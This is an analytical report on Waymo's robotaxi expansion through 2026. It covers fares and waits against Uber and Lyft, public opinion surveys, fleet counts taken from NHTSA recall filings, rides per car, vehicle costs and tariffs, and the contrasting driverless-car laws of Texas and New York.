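In the first study, Waymo cost 31% more than Uber and 41% more than Lyft, and had the longest waits, according to Automotive World. The combination of high prices and long waits suggests that Waymo had more customers than its cars could serve, because a company short of customers would have had idle cars nearby and a reason to charge less. High prices alone might only reflect Waymo's costs.

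By Obi's second study, Waymo's premium had narrowed to between 12% and 27%. Obi's chief executive, Ashwini Anburajan, thinks the novelty is wearing off in the Bay Area, which would force Waymo to price more competitively. But Waymo's average fare fell by only 74 cents, while Uber's rose by $1.89, so Uber's increase accounts for about 70% of the narrowing between them. The second study also covered the holidays, when demand may have pushed up Uber's and Lyft's fares. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports that Tesla's customers paid less than half Waymo's fare but waited nearly three times as long.

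Most people who have tried Waymo say they like it. In Obi's first study, 70% of them preferred it to Uber or Lyft. JD Power's *Robotaxis vs. Rideshare Vehicles* reports on a survey that asked robotaxi riders about several situations in which both kinds of ride cost the same. In one, 77% would have chosen the robotaxi. People who disliked the idea mostly never became riders, so these figures do not predict what future customers will think.

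Receipts are better evidence that riders come back. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed 268 established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025. It compared their trips in the first half of 2025 with those in the first half of 2026.

Before trying Waymo, riders averaged 18.6 Uber trips and about 4.2 Lyft trips in six months. A year later, they averaged about 16.0 Uber trips and 9.3 Lyft and Waymo trips combined. If their Lyft use stayed the same, about five of those 9.3 trips were with Waymo, or a little under one a month.

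Uber trips by customers who tried Waymo fell by 13.8%, almost the same drop as among Uber customers in the same areas who never used it. That suggests Waymo rides were mostly extra trips, but YipitData cautions against treating the comparison as cause and effect. The Waymo users had chosen to try it, and they already took 72% more Uber trips than the other group.

### A membership that sells shorter waits

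In June 2026 Waymo began selling a $29.99 monthly membership, Waymo Premier, to invited riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Members get priority for pickups, 10% of each fare back as credit, early access to new cities and five free cancellations a month (Waymo, 2026). *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) describes the membership as a way to get recurring revenue where demand is highest.

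The 10% credit covers the membership fee only once a rider spends $300 a month, or about 15 rides at Obi's average fare. Members who ride less are paying mainly for the other benefits, especially shorter waits. Priority is worth buying only if other customers are waiting, so the offer suggests that cars were still scarce at busy times in Waymo's three oldest markets.

### Crash statistics, accidents and opinion

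Researchers have done little to test whether crash statistics change people's minds about driverless cars. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, told survey respondents that about 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year and that human error, distraction or intoxication plays a part in an estimated 90% of these deaths. These facts concern human drivers, so the survey could not show how people respond to a driverless car's own record. To test that properly, researchers would need to show Waymo's results to a random half of respondents and compare their answers with the other half's.

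Without such an experiment, the best evidence is that opinion barely moved while Waymo's record improved. In May 2026, YouGov asked which was currently safer to ride in, a driverless car or one driven by an average person. Only 7% chose the driverless car, and 65% chose the person. The question covered all driverless cars, including those of companies that publish no usable crash rates, so people who chose the person were not necessarily wrong about Waymo. Still, such a lopsided result suggests that most people had not heard about Waymo's record or did not believe it.

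These surveys all came before July 2026, when the insurance institute published its independent count. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* called that study a milestone for earning public trust. By October, *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) had reported that Americans might be warming to self-driving cars, but the timing does not show that the study was the reason.

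Some people would refuse to ride in a robotaxi whatever the safety data showed. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a March 2026 poll of 2,081 Americans in which 53% were unwilling to use one. Trust remained limited even when respondents were asked to assume that the cars were completely safe.

News of a single crash can shift opinion, though not always by much. Insurance Journal's *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* (2016) reports that consumer interest fell about three points after news of a Tesla crash, while awareness of the technology rose about ten. The Uber death in Tempe seems to have had a larger effect. In December 2017, 63% of drivers told AAA they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reported that fear rose again after the crash. In AAA's next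 annual survey, the share was 71%, according to *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*.

AAA's measure also changes for other reasons. The share of respondents who were afraid had fallen 15 points during 2017, and it jumped from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, as Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports. Nearly everyone hears about a death involving a self-driving car, but few Americans have had a good first ride, which probably changes a person's opinion more than statistics or accident news does.

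### Tolerance among people who don't ride

Waymo can gain customers even as public opinion of it worsens. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of the brand declined during 2026, while the share who would consider using it rose.

A politician could draw on substantial public opposition to driverless taxis. In YouGov's May survey, 51% of Americans opposed allowing them in their own city or town and 31% were in favor, while 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars. About three-quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents thought communities should have a say in how transportation uses AI. Texans may be more welcoming. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that they support self-driving vehicles but also want stronger safety standards.

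Much of this opposition is about job losses rather than crashes. YouGov's respondents chose job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis as often as technical malfunctions, at 59% each. UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*, which analyzes survey data from 2021, reports that about 85% expected widespread driverless cars to eliminate jobs in ride-hailing and delivery. A better safety record would not resolve that concern, and might increase it by helping the cars spread.

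Small incidents can matter politically too. In October 2025 a Waymo killed KitKat, a cat well known in its San Francisco neighborhood, and weeks later another Waymo hit a small dog. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025), protests followed, and Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, called on state lawmakers to let residents vote on driverless cars. Waymo responded by citing its low rate of injury crashes.

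Vandalism is weak evidence of general opinion, because a few people can burn a car whatever most residents think. Besides the car burned in San Francisco's Chinatown in 2024, protesters burned several Waymos in Los Angeles in June 2025, and the company temporarily stopped serving part of the city. Those protests were about immigration raids, and the cars may have been convenient targets. Waymo's total rides kept growing after both episodes.

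### When distrust could start to limit rides

Distrust did not limit rides in San Francisco or Los Angeles while Waymo had waiting lists there, because another willing rider would only have made the list longer. The same was probably true in early 2026 in Dallas, which also had a list. Distrust may have limited rides in the Phoenix suburbs in 2021, when demand there was weak, but poor publicity may be a better explanation.

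YouGov's figures allow a rough estimate of when willing customers might run short. In May 2026, 19% of respondents, equivalent to about 50 million adults, believed that driverless taxis operated in their city or town. If 13% of them would "definitely" want to ride, the same as the national share, that is 6.5 million people. If each took one ride a month, close to the rate among YipitData's adopters, they would take 1.5 million rides a week, three times Waymo's weekly total in March 2026.

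If Waymo's fleet grows fivefold by the end of 2027 as planned, and rides grow in proportion, it will need customers for 2.5 million rides a week. It would have to attract people who say they would only "probably" want to ride, persuade existing customers to ride more often, or open in more cities. The survey-based estimate of demand could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because some people misjudge whether the service is available and many who say they want a ride would not pay for one every month. If Waymo cut fares while waits were already short, that would be a clearer sign that demand was not keeping up.

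Public tolerance could limit growth sooner, because a state or city can keep driverless taxis out no matter how many of its residents want to ride in them.

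## Waymo's fleet: how many cars, and how many rides per car

When Waymo published its first significant result on injury crashes, in December 2023, it had 444 cars that could drive without a human. Each car would have had to give 161 rides a day for that fleet to reach 500,000 rides a week. So driverless taxis could not have spread without many more cars, whatever regulators and riders thought of them. But Waymo did not always use its existing cars heavily, so a shortage of vehicles can explain only part of the delay.

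Two numbers determine how many rides Waymo gives:

weekly rides = cars × rides per car per day × 7

### Counting the cars

Waymo rarely announces its fleet size, so the best dated counts come from its recalls. A company that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA how many vehicles have it. Waymo owns all its cars and they share software, so a software recall usually covers every car capable of driverless operation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) lists 444 vehicles. Waymo filed it after two of its cars, minutes apart, hit the same pickup truck while it was being towed at an angle.

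Later filings list 672 cars in early June 2024 (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, 2024), 3,067 in November 2025 (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025) and 3,791 on April 20, 2026 (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo recalled 4,488 cars in late November 2026 (Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

Waymo submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) in May 2025, but its count of 1,212 covers cars running software from before November 7, 2024, so it is not the size of the fleet in May 2025. By then, Waymo was operating more than 1,500 cars, according to The Robot Report.

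| Date | Cars | Paid rides a week | Rides per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 444 | 10,000 to 25,000 (estimate) | 3 to 8 |
| June 2024 | 672 | 50,000 (in May) | 11 |
| August 2024 | about 900 (estimate) | 100,000 | 16 |
| May 2025 | over 1,500 | over 250,000 | 24 |
| November 2025 | 3,067 | 400,000 to 450,000 (estimate) | 19 to 21 |
| March 2026 | about 3,700 (estimate) | 500,000 | 19 |
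| November 2026 | 4,488 | 550,000 to 700,000 (estimate) | 18 to 22 |

The fleet estimates for August 2024 and March 2026 assume steady growth between the recall counts before and after each date. The upper ride figure for December 2023 assumes that rides grew at a constant percentage rate from May 2023 to May 2024. The upper ride figure for November 2025 is an estimate for December from *Waymo*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies.

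Oh reported 500,000 weekly rides in March and a fleet of "more than 3,000" cars, which works out to about 24 rides per car per day. But the fleet count dates from December 2025, and Waymo kept adding cars over the winter. With about 3,700 cars, the figure is about 19.

All these ratios are rough. The recall counts include cars that were testing, under repair or waiting for a new city to open, so the cars serving passengers gave more rides per car than the table shows. The May 2025 count covers only cars operating in four cities, which makes that month look busier than the others. If Waymo had another 300 cars that could drive themselves but were not in service, the ratio for that month would be 20 instead of 24.

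### More cars or busier cars

Weekly rides equal the number of cars multiplied by the weekly rides per car, so logarithms can divide the growth in rides between the two. Between May 2024 and May 2025, weekly rides grew by a factor of 5 and the fleet by a factor of 2.23. The larger fleet therefore accounts for log 2.23 ÷ log 5, or 50%, of the growth, and more rides per car account for the other half.

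| Period | Rides | Cars | Rides per car | Share of growth from more cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to August 2024 | × 2.0 | × 1.3 | × 1.5 | 42% |
| August 2024 to May 2025 | × 2.5 | × 1.7 | × 1.5 | 56% |
| May 2025 to March 2026 | × 2.0 | × 2.5 | × 0.8 | all of it |
| May 2024 to March 2026 | × 10 | × 5.5 | × 1.8 | 74% |

In the summer of 2024, when Waymo dropped its San Francisco waiting list and rides doubled in three months, more of the growth came from increasing rides per car than from adding cars. Since spring 2025, all the growth has come from a larger fleet. The apparent drop in rides per car after May 2025 may be due to the change in what the counts cover. If Waymo had 1,800 cars in May 2025 instead of 1,500, rides per car would have stayed about level until March 2026, and the larger fleet would account for about 60% of the first year's growth.

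Waymo's rides per car differ widely between California and the rest of the country. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's fleet counts for September 2026 of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California that month, or at most 24 per car per day. The rest of the country had about 1,700 cars. If the national total was between 500,000 and 550,000 rides a week, those cars averaged 12 to 16 rides each per day.

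Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month nationally is almost certainly too high. He scaled it up from 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area, but state records show only 1.53 million rides in all of California in September.

### Jaguars, Chinese vans and tariffs

Nearly all of Waymo's cars are Jaguar I-Paces, which Jaguar no longer makes. In May 2026 Waymo had 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation driving system used in the Jaguars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

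The successor is an electric van that Waymo calls the Ojai, built in China by Zeekr, a brand of the carmaker Geely. *Waymo imported 3,200 Chinese-built Zeekr EVs through the Port of LA* (Santana, 2026) reports that most of the 3,200 vans arrived in 2026, despite a 127.5% tariff that keeps Chinese electric cars out of American showrooms. The count comes from shipping records that do not list Waymo as the buyer, but Zeekr has no other partner in the United States.

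Even with the tariff, the van is probably much cheaper than the Jaguar. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *关税高达127.5%也划算！* (2026), puts the van's declared value at about $38,000. The tariff adds about $48,000 and Waymo's sensors and computers about $25,000, for a total of roughly $111,000. The same report puts an equipped Jaguar I-Pace at more than $200,000. All of these figures are estimates, and Sacra's estimate for an equipped robotaxi is lower, at $80,000 or more.

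On these figures, Waymo would have paid about $155 million in tariffs on 3,200 vans. That is 1% of what it raised in February 2026, so the tariff cannot have slowed its expansion much.

A federal rule on connected vehicles could be more serious because it restricts Chinese software and hardware outright. Waymo imports the vans without automated driving or internet connections, then installs its own system in Mesa, Arizona, with the auto supplier Magna. According to 凤凰网, the rule also exempts earlier agreements, and Waymo and Geely announced theirs in 2021. If federal officials narrowed that exemption, Waymo could lose its main source of new vehicles.

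Vans have reached the United States much faster than they have entered service. In mid-August 2026, little more than 100 of the 3,200 vans were operating in Los Angeles and San Francisco. By late November, the whole fleet had 4,488 vehicles. If Waymo still had all 3,871 cars with the older system, at most about 620 vans were ready for driverless operation, and more than 2,500 were waiting for equipment or approval, or being used in tests.

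The fleet has grown more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. Waymo added about 155 cars a month in the year to November 2025, 130 a month from then until April 2026, and 100 a month since. Stumpf reports that Waymo aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, but it would need to add about 3,500 in roughly a month to get there. To have 20,000 by the end of 2027, it would need to add about 1,200 a month, twelve times the recent rate.

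Imports of around 300 vans a month would not be enough for that, so the plan also depends on Hyundai. The Korean carmaker says it will build "tens of thousands" of its electric Ioniq 5 for Waymo, and Oh mentions reports of 50,000. The restrictions on Chinese vehicles would not apply to Hyundai's cars. But there is reason to be cautious about announced numbers, since Waymo ended up with fewer than a fifth of the 20,000 Jaguars it had planned for in 2018.

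### What limits rides per car

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California and gave 4.08 million rides, by Hubbard's count. That is 8.2 miles per ride, with a passenger aboard for 4.25 of them. Assuming an average speed of 15 mph, including time at traffic lights, each ride takes 33 minutes of driving, so a car driving around the clock could give about 44 rides a day. A car that gives 24 rides a day drives for about 13 hours, which leaves 11 for charging, cleaning, repairs and waiting.

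Waymo can't fill all of those 11 hours with rides, because few people want a taxi at four in the morning. A fleet large enough for Friday evening has idle cars on Tuesday night. Cars can therefore be scarce at busy hours and still be underused over the whole day. In the winter of 2025–26, Waymo's customers still waited longer than Uber's, and since June some have been able to pay for priority, although the average car was probably off the road for much of the day.

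Quiet hours are the best time to charge and clean the cars, but only if the depots have enough chargers and workers. Otherwise some cars have to charge when customers want them. Stumpf points out that people still vacuum the cars and plug them in. Waymo hires outside companies such as Moove to do some of this work. Depots also need land near riders, because driving to a distant charger adds miles without a passenger. There is little public evidence on how often depots have limited service in a city.

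A car's distance to its next passenger depends on how many cars Waymo has per square mile. If idle cars are scattered at random, with *d* of them per square mile, the average straight-line distance from a customer to the nearest one is 1 ÷ (2√*d*) miles. In September 2026 Waymo had about 7.5 cars per square mile in Los Angeles and about one in Houston. If a quarter of the cars were idle, the nearest one would be on average about 0.4 miles from a customer in Los Angeles and about a mile away in Houston.

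A small fleet wastes more time on pickups, which may help explain why Waymo's cars each give fewer rides outside California. Adding cars to a city can let each one give more rides, as long as the city also gains enough new customers.

Slower routes also reduce the number of rides each car can complete. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for at least five weeks from May 19, 2026, and eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* noted that the detours could lengthen rides. In the 2023 race across Phoenix, the Waymo on ordinary streets took twice as long as the Tesla on the freeway, so a car making only trips like that would complete half as many as one taking the freeway.

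Remote assistance looks like a weaker limit. The 161,824 assisted stops in California last quarter average 73 an hour. If each took a staff member five minutes, which is a guess, about six people would be busy at any moment on average. Waymo would need several times as many to cover peaks, breaks and requests that the count leaves out, but that is still a small staff for a fleet of 2,100 cars. The need for help does grow with the fleet. Hubbard finds 4.9 assisted stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, so cars driving around empty need as much help per mile as the rest.

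### What a ride earns and what the car costs

Waymo does not publish its revenue. Sacra estimates that it was running at an annual rate of $125 million at the end of 2024, $284 million at the end of 2025 and $355 million in February 2026. That works out to about $12 per ride at the end of 2025, based on 450,000 rides a week, and $17 in February 2026, based on 400,000. The gap shows how rough the estimates are. At $15 a ride and 20 rides a day, a car would bring in about $110,000 a year, roughly the estimated cost of one van.

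The share of each fare that pays for the car depends heavily on how busy the car is. The figures below assume that each car lasts five years.

| Vehicle (estimated cost) | Vehicle cost per ride at 11 rides a day | At 20 rides a day |
|---|---|---|
| Jaguar I-Pace ($200,000) | $10.00 | $5.50 |
| Zeekr van ($111,000) | $5.50 | $3.00 |

In mid-2024, the Jaguar alone may have cost Waymo about $10 per ride, before electricity, cleaning, insurance and staff. Waymo nearly halved that cost by giving more rides per car, without changing the vehicle. Switching to the van would save about another $2.50 per ride. Musk's argument that expensive cars held Waymo back was therefore stronger in 2024, when each car spent most of the day without a passenger, than it is now.

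Waymo almost certainly still loses a lot of money, but outsiders can't tell how much, because Alphabet combines Waymo's results with those of other businesses. Sacra notes that Alphabet recorded a $2.1 billion charge for employee compensation tied to Waymo's higher valuation. That charge is about six times Waymo's estimated annual revenue.

Investors have covered the losses. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, at a valuation above $45 billion. It raised another $16 billion in February 2026, mostly from Alphabet, at a valuation of $126 billion. Waymo said it would use the money from the second round to expand its fleet and staff and to enter more cities.

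Cars account for a small part of these sums. Waymo's fleet grew by about 2,600 between November 2024 and April 2026. At $200,000 each, those cars would have cost about $520 million, less than a tenth of the 2024 round. The 15,500 more it needs to reach 20,000 would cost about $1.7 billion at the van's estimated price, or about a third of the $5 billion it borrowed in October 2026. Waymo also has to pay for salaries, research and depots from the money it raises, but after October 2024 it could have paid for a much larger fleet than it had.

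### Did Waymo hold back its own fleet?

In the first months after the safety evidence appeared, Waymo's rides were limited by how much it was ready and willing to use its fleet, not by the number of cars. In late 2023, its cars averaged between three and eight rides a day, while more than 100,000 people had joined the San Francisco waiting list. At 24 rides a day each, 444 cars could have given about 75,000 rides a week, at least three times what Waymo was giving. Some of the cars were surely being used for testing, and the depots may not have been ready to support more hours.

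The evidence that manufacturing drove Waymo's growth is strongest between May 2025 and March 2026. Rides per car had stopped rising, so Waymo could grow only by adding vehicles, and when it roughly doubled its fleet, rides doubled too. It is unclear from the timing why Waymo added so many cars then. Either the money it raised in October 2024 or its researchers' first significant result on serious injuries, published in May 2025, could have led it to expand.

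A lack of money or vehicles is a weaker explanation for the slow rollout of the vans. About 600 reached the United States before 2026, yet little more than 100 were in service by mid-August. Waymo had been adding 155 Jaguars a month, so it could evidently equip cars faster than that. The van carries a new, sixth-generation system, and Waymo approves each vehicle separately for each use. Waiting for permission was part of the delay in California. According to Sacra, the CPUC cleared the van for Waymo's whole territory only in August 2026. But Arizona required no such approval. Waymo was most likely still testing and refining the new system, though slow production in Mesa may also have contributed.

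Waymo had good reason to take its time, because a software fault reaches every car at once. In September 2025 it sent out an update that made some cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus still had its stop sign out. According to NHTSA, the first known case was on September 22, engineers found the cause in October, and every car had the fix by November 17. Nobody was hurt, but the cars drew 12 citations. At the same rate, a fleet of 20,000 cars instead of 3,067 would have drawn nearly 80 citations over those eight weeks.

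Even if Waymo was cautious, it wanted a larger fleet. Its fleet was only a little over half the size it aimed to reach by the end of 2026.

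## Texas and New York: the same crash record under opposite laws

Texas has allowed cars to drive with nobody inside since September 2017, and New York has never allowed it. By September 2026 Waymo had more than 450 cars in four Texas cities and no passengers in New York, although lawmakers in both states had access to the same crash data. A state can evidently keep driverless taxis out however good their safety record is. But legalizing them doesn't bring them in right away. Waymo did not open in Texas until March 2025, seven and a half years after the law allowed it.

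States can differ this much because the federal government regulates how cars are built, while states license drivers and write traffic laws. A driverless car has no driver to license, so each state had to decide what to require instead.

### What Texas requires

The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles* passed the Senate 31 to 0 and the House 137 to 1 in spring 2017. It lets a car drive itself on public roads if the car can obey traffic laws, carries a recording device, meets federal vehicle standards, and is registered and insured. Companies did not have to apply for permission or publish crash data. The act also forbids cities to regulate the cars, so Austin cannot cap their number or require a local permit.

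The legislators cannot have been responding to crash statistics, since no company yet had a driverless crash record. Eight years later, when Waymo had one, Texas made its rules slightly stricter. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025) requires any company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver to get state authorization. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles could enforce this requirement from May 28, 2026, according to its *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

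The authorization is easy to get. A company must state in writing that its cars meet roughly the 2017 conditions and can stop safely if the automation fails. It must also give the state a plan with instructions for firefighters, police and ambulance crews on how to reach the company's staff, tell whether the car is driving itself, and move it off the road. If the paperwork is complete, the department has to approve the application. The authorization is free and never expires, and the department does not ask for crash data.

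Taking an authorization away is much harder. The department must find that a car is unsafe and that its driving has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to, and then give the company time to fix the problem. If the company doesn't fix it, the department can restrict or suspend the authorization. The company then has ten days to request a review, which puts the penalty on hold until the review is decided. If the company then appeals and no hearing takes place within 60 days, it automatically gets its authorization back. The department can suspend a company immediately only for missing or outdated documents, whereas California's suspension of Cruise took effect immediately.

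Nobody was hurt when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin in late 2025, so under the new law officials would have had to argue that serious injury was likely. Police can still issue traffic tickets, which go to the company that holds the authorization.

### The steps and time needed to open a city

Philadelphia is a recent example of how Waymo prepares to launch in a city. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo, now being tested in Philly, has a safer track record*, employees began driving the cars manually in summer 2025, in the most complicated parts of the city, and later covered more neighborhoods at all hours. In December, with permission from Pennsylvania's transportation department, the cars started driving themselves with a specialist behind the wheel. The next step is to remove the specialist and carry employees, then the public. In July 2026, about a year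 after it began, Waymo was still testing with specialists and needed further state approval to carry passengers.

The early driving produces a detailed map of lanes, curbs, signs and signals, which the software compares with what the car's sensors detect. Much of what the software learned in other cities carries over, since a pedestrian in Dallas looks much like one in Phoenix. It still has to cope with unfamiliar junctions, local driving habits and different weather, and preparation can miss some of these. Landymore (2026), in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, mentions that Waymo's cars in Atlanta have repeatedly driven into flooded stretches of road. In Denver, the company will carry paying passengers through a winter of regular snow for the first time.

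The table counts the months between Waymo's announcement that it would serve a city and its first rides for the general public there.

| City | Announced | Opened to the public | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | August 2023 | March 2025 | 19 |
| Atlanta | September 2024 | June 2025 | 9 |
| Miami | December 2024 | January 2026 | 13 |
| Dallas | July 2025 | February 2026 | 7 |
| Denver | September 2025 | September 2026 | 12 |
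| San Diego | November 2025 | September 2026 | 10 |
| Tampa | November 2025 | September 2026 | 10 |

Announcement dates are an imperfect starting point, because Waymo had sometimes tested in a city before naming it. Still, the time from announcement to opening fell by about half after Austin and has shown no clear trend since. Waymo opened more cities per year mainly by preparing several at once. It opened two in 2025 and eight between January and September 1, 2026, including Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which all opened in February.

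The stage when only employees could ride in the driverless cars did become much shorter. It lasted a year in Austin, but about three months in the four cities that opened in February 2026. A small fleet can't drive enough in three months to produce meaningful local crash statistics, so Waymo was relying on its record elsewhere, which Texas and Florida allowed.

Waymo had driverless commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas on September 1, 2026, according to Herger. The accompanying list of fleets has a fourteenth entry, Nashville, with more than 100 cars. Waymo probably had not opened Nashville to everyone, because it had ten cities in June and added three on September 1. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo removed the safety drivers in Nashville in February. According to the same report, Waymo can sometimes go from mapping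 to paid rides in a few months, but progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

### The Uber service in Austin and Atlanta

In Austin and Atlanta, passengers order rides through Uber's app, which may send either a Waymo or a human driver. Waymo supplies the cars and the automated driving, and Uber manages charging, cleaning and repairs.

This arrangement could speed up growth because Uber already has customers in both cities and its human drivers can take requests when no Waymo is nearby, so a small fleet does not mean long waits. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in May 2025 that the roughly 100 Waymos in Austin each completed more trips a day than 99% of the city's Uber drivers. But many Uber drivers work only a few hours, while a Waymo can run day and night.

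Fleet sizes show no clear benefit from Waymo's partnership with Uber. On September 1, 2026, Waymo had a little over 200 cars each in Atlanta, 14 months after opening there with Uber, and Miami, seven months after opening there through its own app. Waymo was adding cars nationally no faster in 2026 than in 2025, so a larger supply does not explain why Miami caught up. Both cities had about two cars per square mile, as did Austin and Dallas.

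Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said the company used partners early on because it lacked scale. She called the result "a little bit of a crapshoot", since riders who wanted a Waymo might not get one. Waymo plans to end Uber's exclusive arrangement in both cities in January 2028 and let people use its own app, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), quoting Bloomberg. The partnership probably made the first months easier, particularly in Austin, but Waymo has since opened cities without one.

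Waymo works with Uber's rival Lyft in Nashville. Uber is preparing its own robotaxis with the carmaker Lucid and the software company Nuro. Gil (2026) reports in *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* that Uber expected to launch them in the San Francisco Bay Area in late 2026 and in Houston by mid-2027, and that the original agreement was for at least 20,000 cars.

### New York's proposal and its withdrawal

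New York law requires a driver to keep a hand on the steering wheel, except in tests with a licensed person in the car. In August 2025, New York City gave Waymo a permit to test up to eight cars in Manhattan and part of Brooklyn with a specialist behind the wheel. No law allowed driverless trips, so Waymo could not move on to them as it had in Austin.

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changing this in her January 2026 budget. According to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026), the plan would have allowed commercial pilots in the state outside New York City. Cities such as Buffalo and Albany could have opted in, and companies would have paid $1 million to participate. Waymo would have needed about 67,000 rides at $15 each to earn that much, but the fee was trivial beside the $16 billion the company raised the following month.

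Hochul withdrew the plan in February, before the legislature had formally considered it. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to opposition from labor unions, safety advocates and the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' group that Uber helps fund. Uber, Waymo's partner in Austin and Atlanta, was therefore backing one of its opponents in New York. Popa also points to the taxi industry and the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Two legislators from the Bronx introduced a bill to ban robotaxis.

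Waymo may not have lobbied hard enough. It spent about $1.1 million lobbying state officials in the first half of 2026, while Uber and a group it funds reported spending $13.8 million (Jefferson, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, 2026). Uber got most of what it wanted, but its campaign was about car insurance, so Waymo did not lose simply because Uber outspent it. Unions that represent many voters would have been a serious obstacle however much Waymo spent.

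In September 2026 a new group called A Better Road Forward began campaigning for driverless cars in New York. Waymo funds and advises it, and its board includes a former speaker of the city council and a former head of the state's motor vehicle department. By then Waymo's permit to test cars in New York City had expired, and no company could run driverless service anywhere in the state. The legislature normally sits from January to June, so the next real chance to change the law is in 2027.

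### What New York's refusal cost in rides

New York is the largest ride-hailing market in the country, but opening it would not have raised Waymo's national total by the full number of rides in the city, because Waymo had a limited number of cars and would have had to take them from elsewhere.

Suppose Waymo had moved 300 cars to New York from cities where each gave about 14 rides a day, roughly the average outside California. If each had given 24 a day in New York, as in California, Waymo would have gained 21,000 rides a week (10 × 300 × 7), about 4% of the national total. Manhattan's slow traffic might have made the gain smaller, but access to such a large market might have encouraged Waymo to build more cars sooner. Waymo will lose more rides by not operating in New York if its fleet grows toward 20,000 and it starts running short of new customers elsewhere.

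### Boston, Washington and other closed cities

Waymo's list of cities in September 2026 did not include Boston or Washington. In Boston, Waymo employees drove the cars by hand in 2025 to map the streets. City councillors responded by proposing to require a human safety operator in every car, which would rule out a driverless service. Washington's law still required a human behind the wheel when Waymo announced its plans for the city in 2025. In February 2026, the company still expected to open there within the year.

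Chicago is in a similar position. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Illinois lawmakers were considering a pilot program while ride-hailing drivers warned of job losses.

Like cities in Texas, Philadelphia cannot regulate the cars directly. Members of its city council joined religious leaders, unions and ride-hailing drivers in asking Pennsylvania to halt Waymo's tests until their concerns about safety and jobs were addressed. They therefore had to persuade officials who answer to voters across the state.

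### The case against driverless taxis

Opponents' most direct argument is that the cars take work from people who drive for a living. In July 2026 Atlanta drivers rallied against Waymo's expansion and circulated a petition for regulation, according to 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026). Their union later asked the city council to consider a fee of $0.50 to $1.00 on each robotaxi ride to pay for retraining. It also wanted to bar robotaxis from airport pickups.

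The evidence from Atlanta is weak. The union reports lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits between them, but Landymore notes that the union has collected no hard data and relies on complaints and screenshots that drivers share in a group chat. Pay could have fallen for other reasons, such as more people signing up to drive.

Waymo's mileage suggests the proposed fund would be small. Its cars drove about 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta in their first 14 months. At California's average of 8.2 miles per ride, that is about 660,000 rides, or 11,000 a week. At that pace, the fee would have raised about $280,000 to $560,000 a year. That money would help some drivers retrain but could not replace much lost income.

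The Gridwise data that Tidmarsh describes provide better evidence from Los Angeles. Drivers' total earnings fell there, but their hourly pay did not necessarily fall, because some drivers may have worked fewer hours, either by choice or because they had fewer customers.

Waymo has probably reduced drivers' earnings in its largest markets, but nobody has measured by how much. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report, cites YipitData's estimate that robotaxis accounted for 15% of the value of ride bookings in Los Angeles and San Francisco and 16% in Phoenix. If all that money would otherwise have gone to rides with human drivers, those rides brought in 15% less in Los Angeles than they would have without robotaxis. The real loss is probably smaller, because some people take a Waymo when they would not have taken an Uber.

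The service also creates some jobs. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) describes former drivers who now clean and service Waymo's cars. The drivers' objection still stands, because one depot worker can look after several cars and drivers who like choosing their hours may not want a shift.

Opponents also want local control. A stalled car blocks a city's buses and fire engines, but Texas cities can't set conditions for the company that owns the car. Hochul's plan would have let local governments decide whether to take part. Waymo prefers statewide rules, and it has some reason to, since without them a taxi could face different requirements partway through a ride from Dallas to a suburb. A state could set safety rules and still let cities decide where cars may stop or wait.

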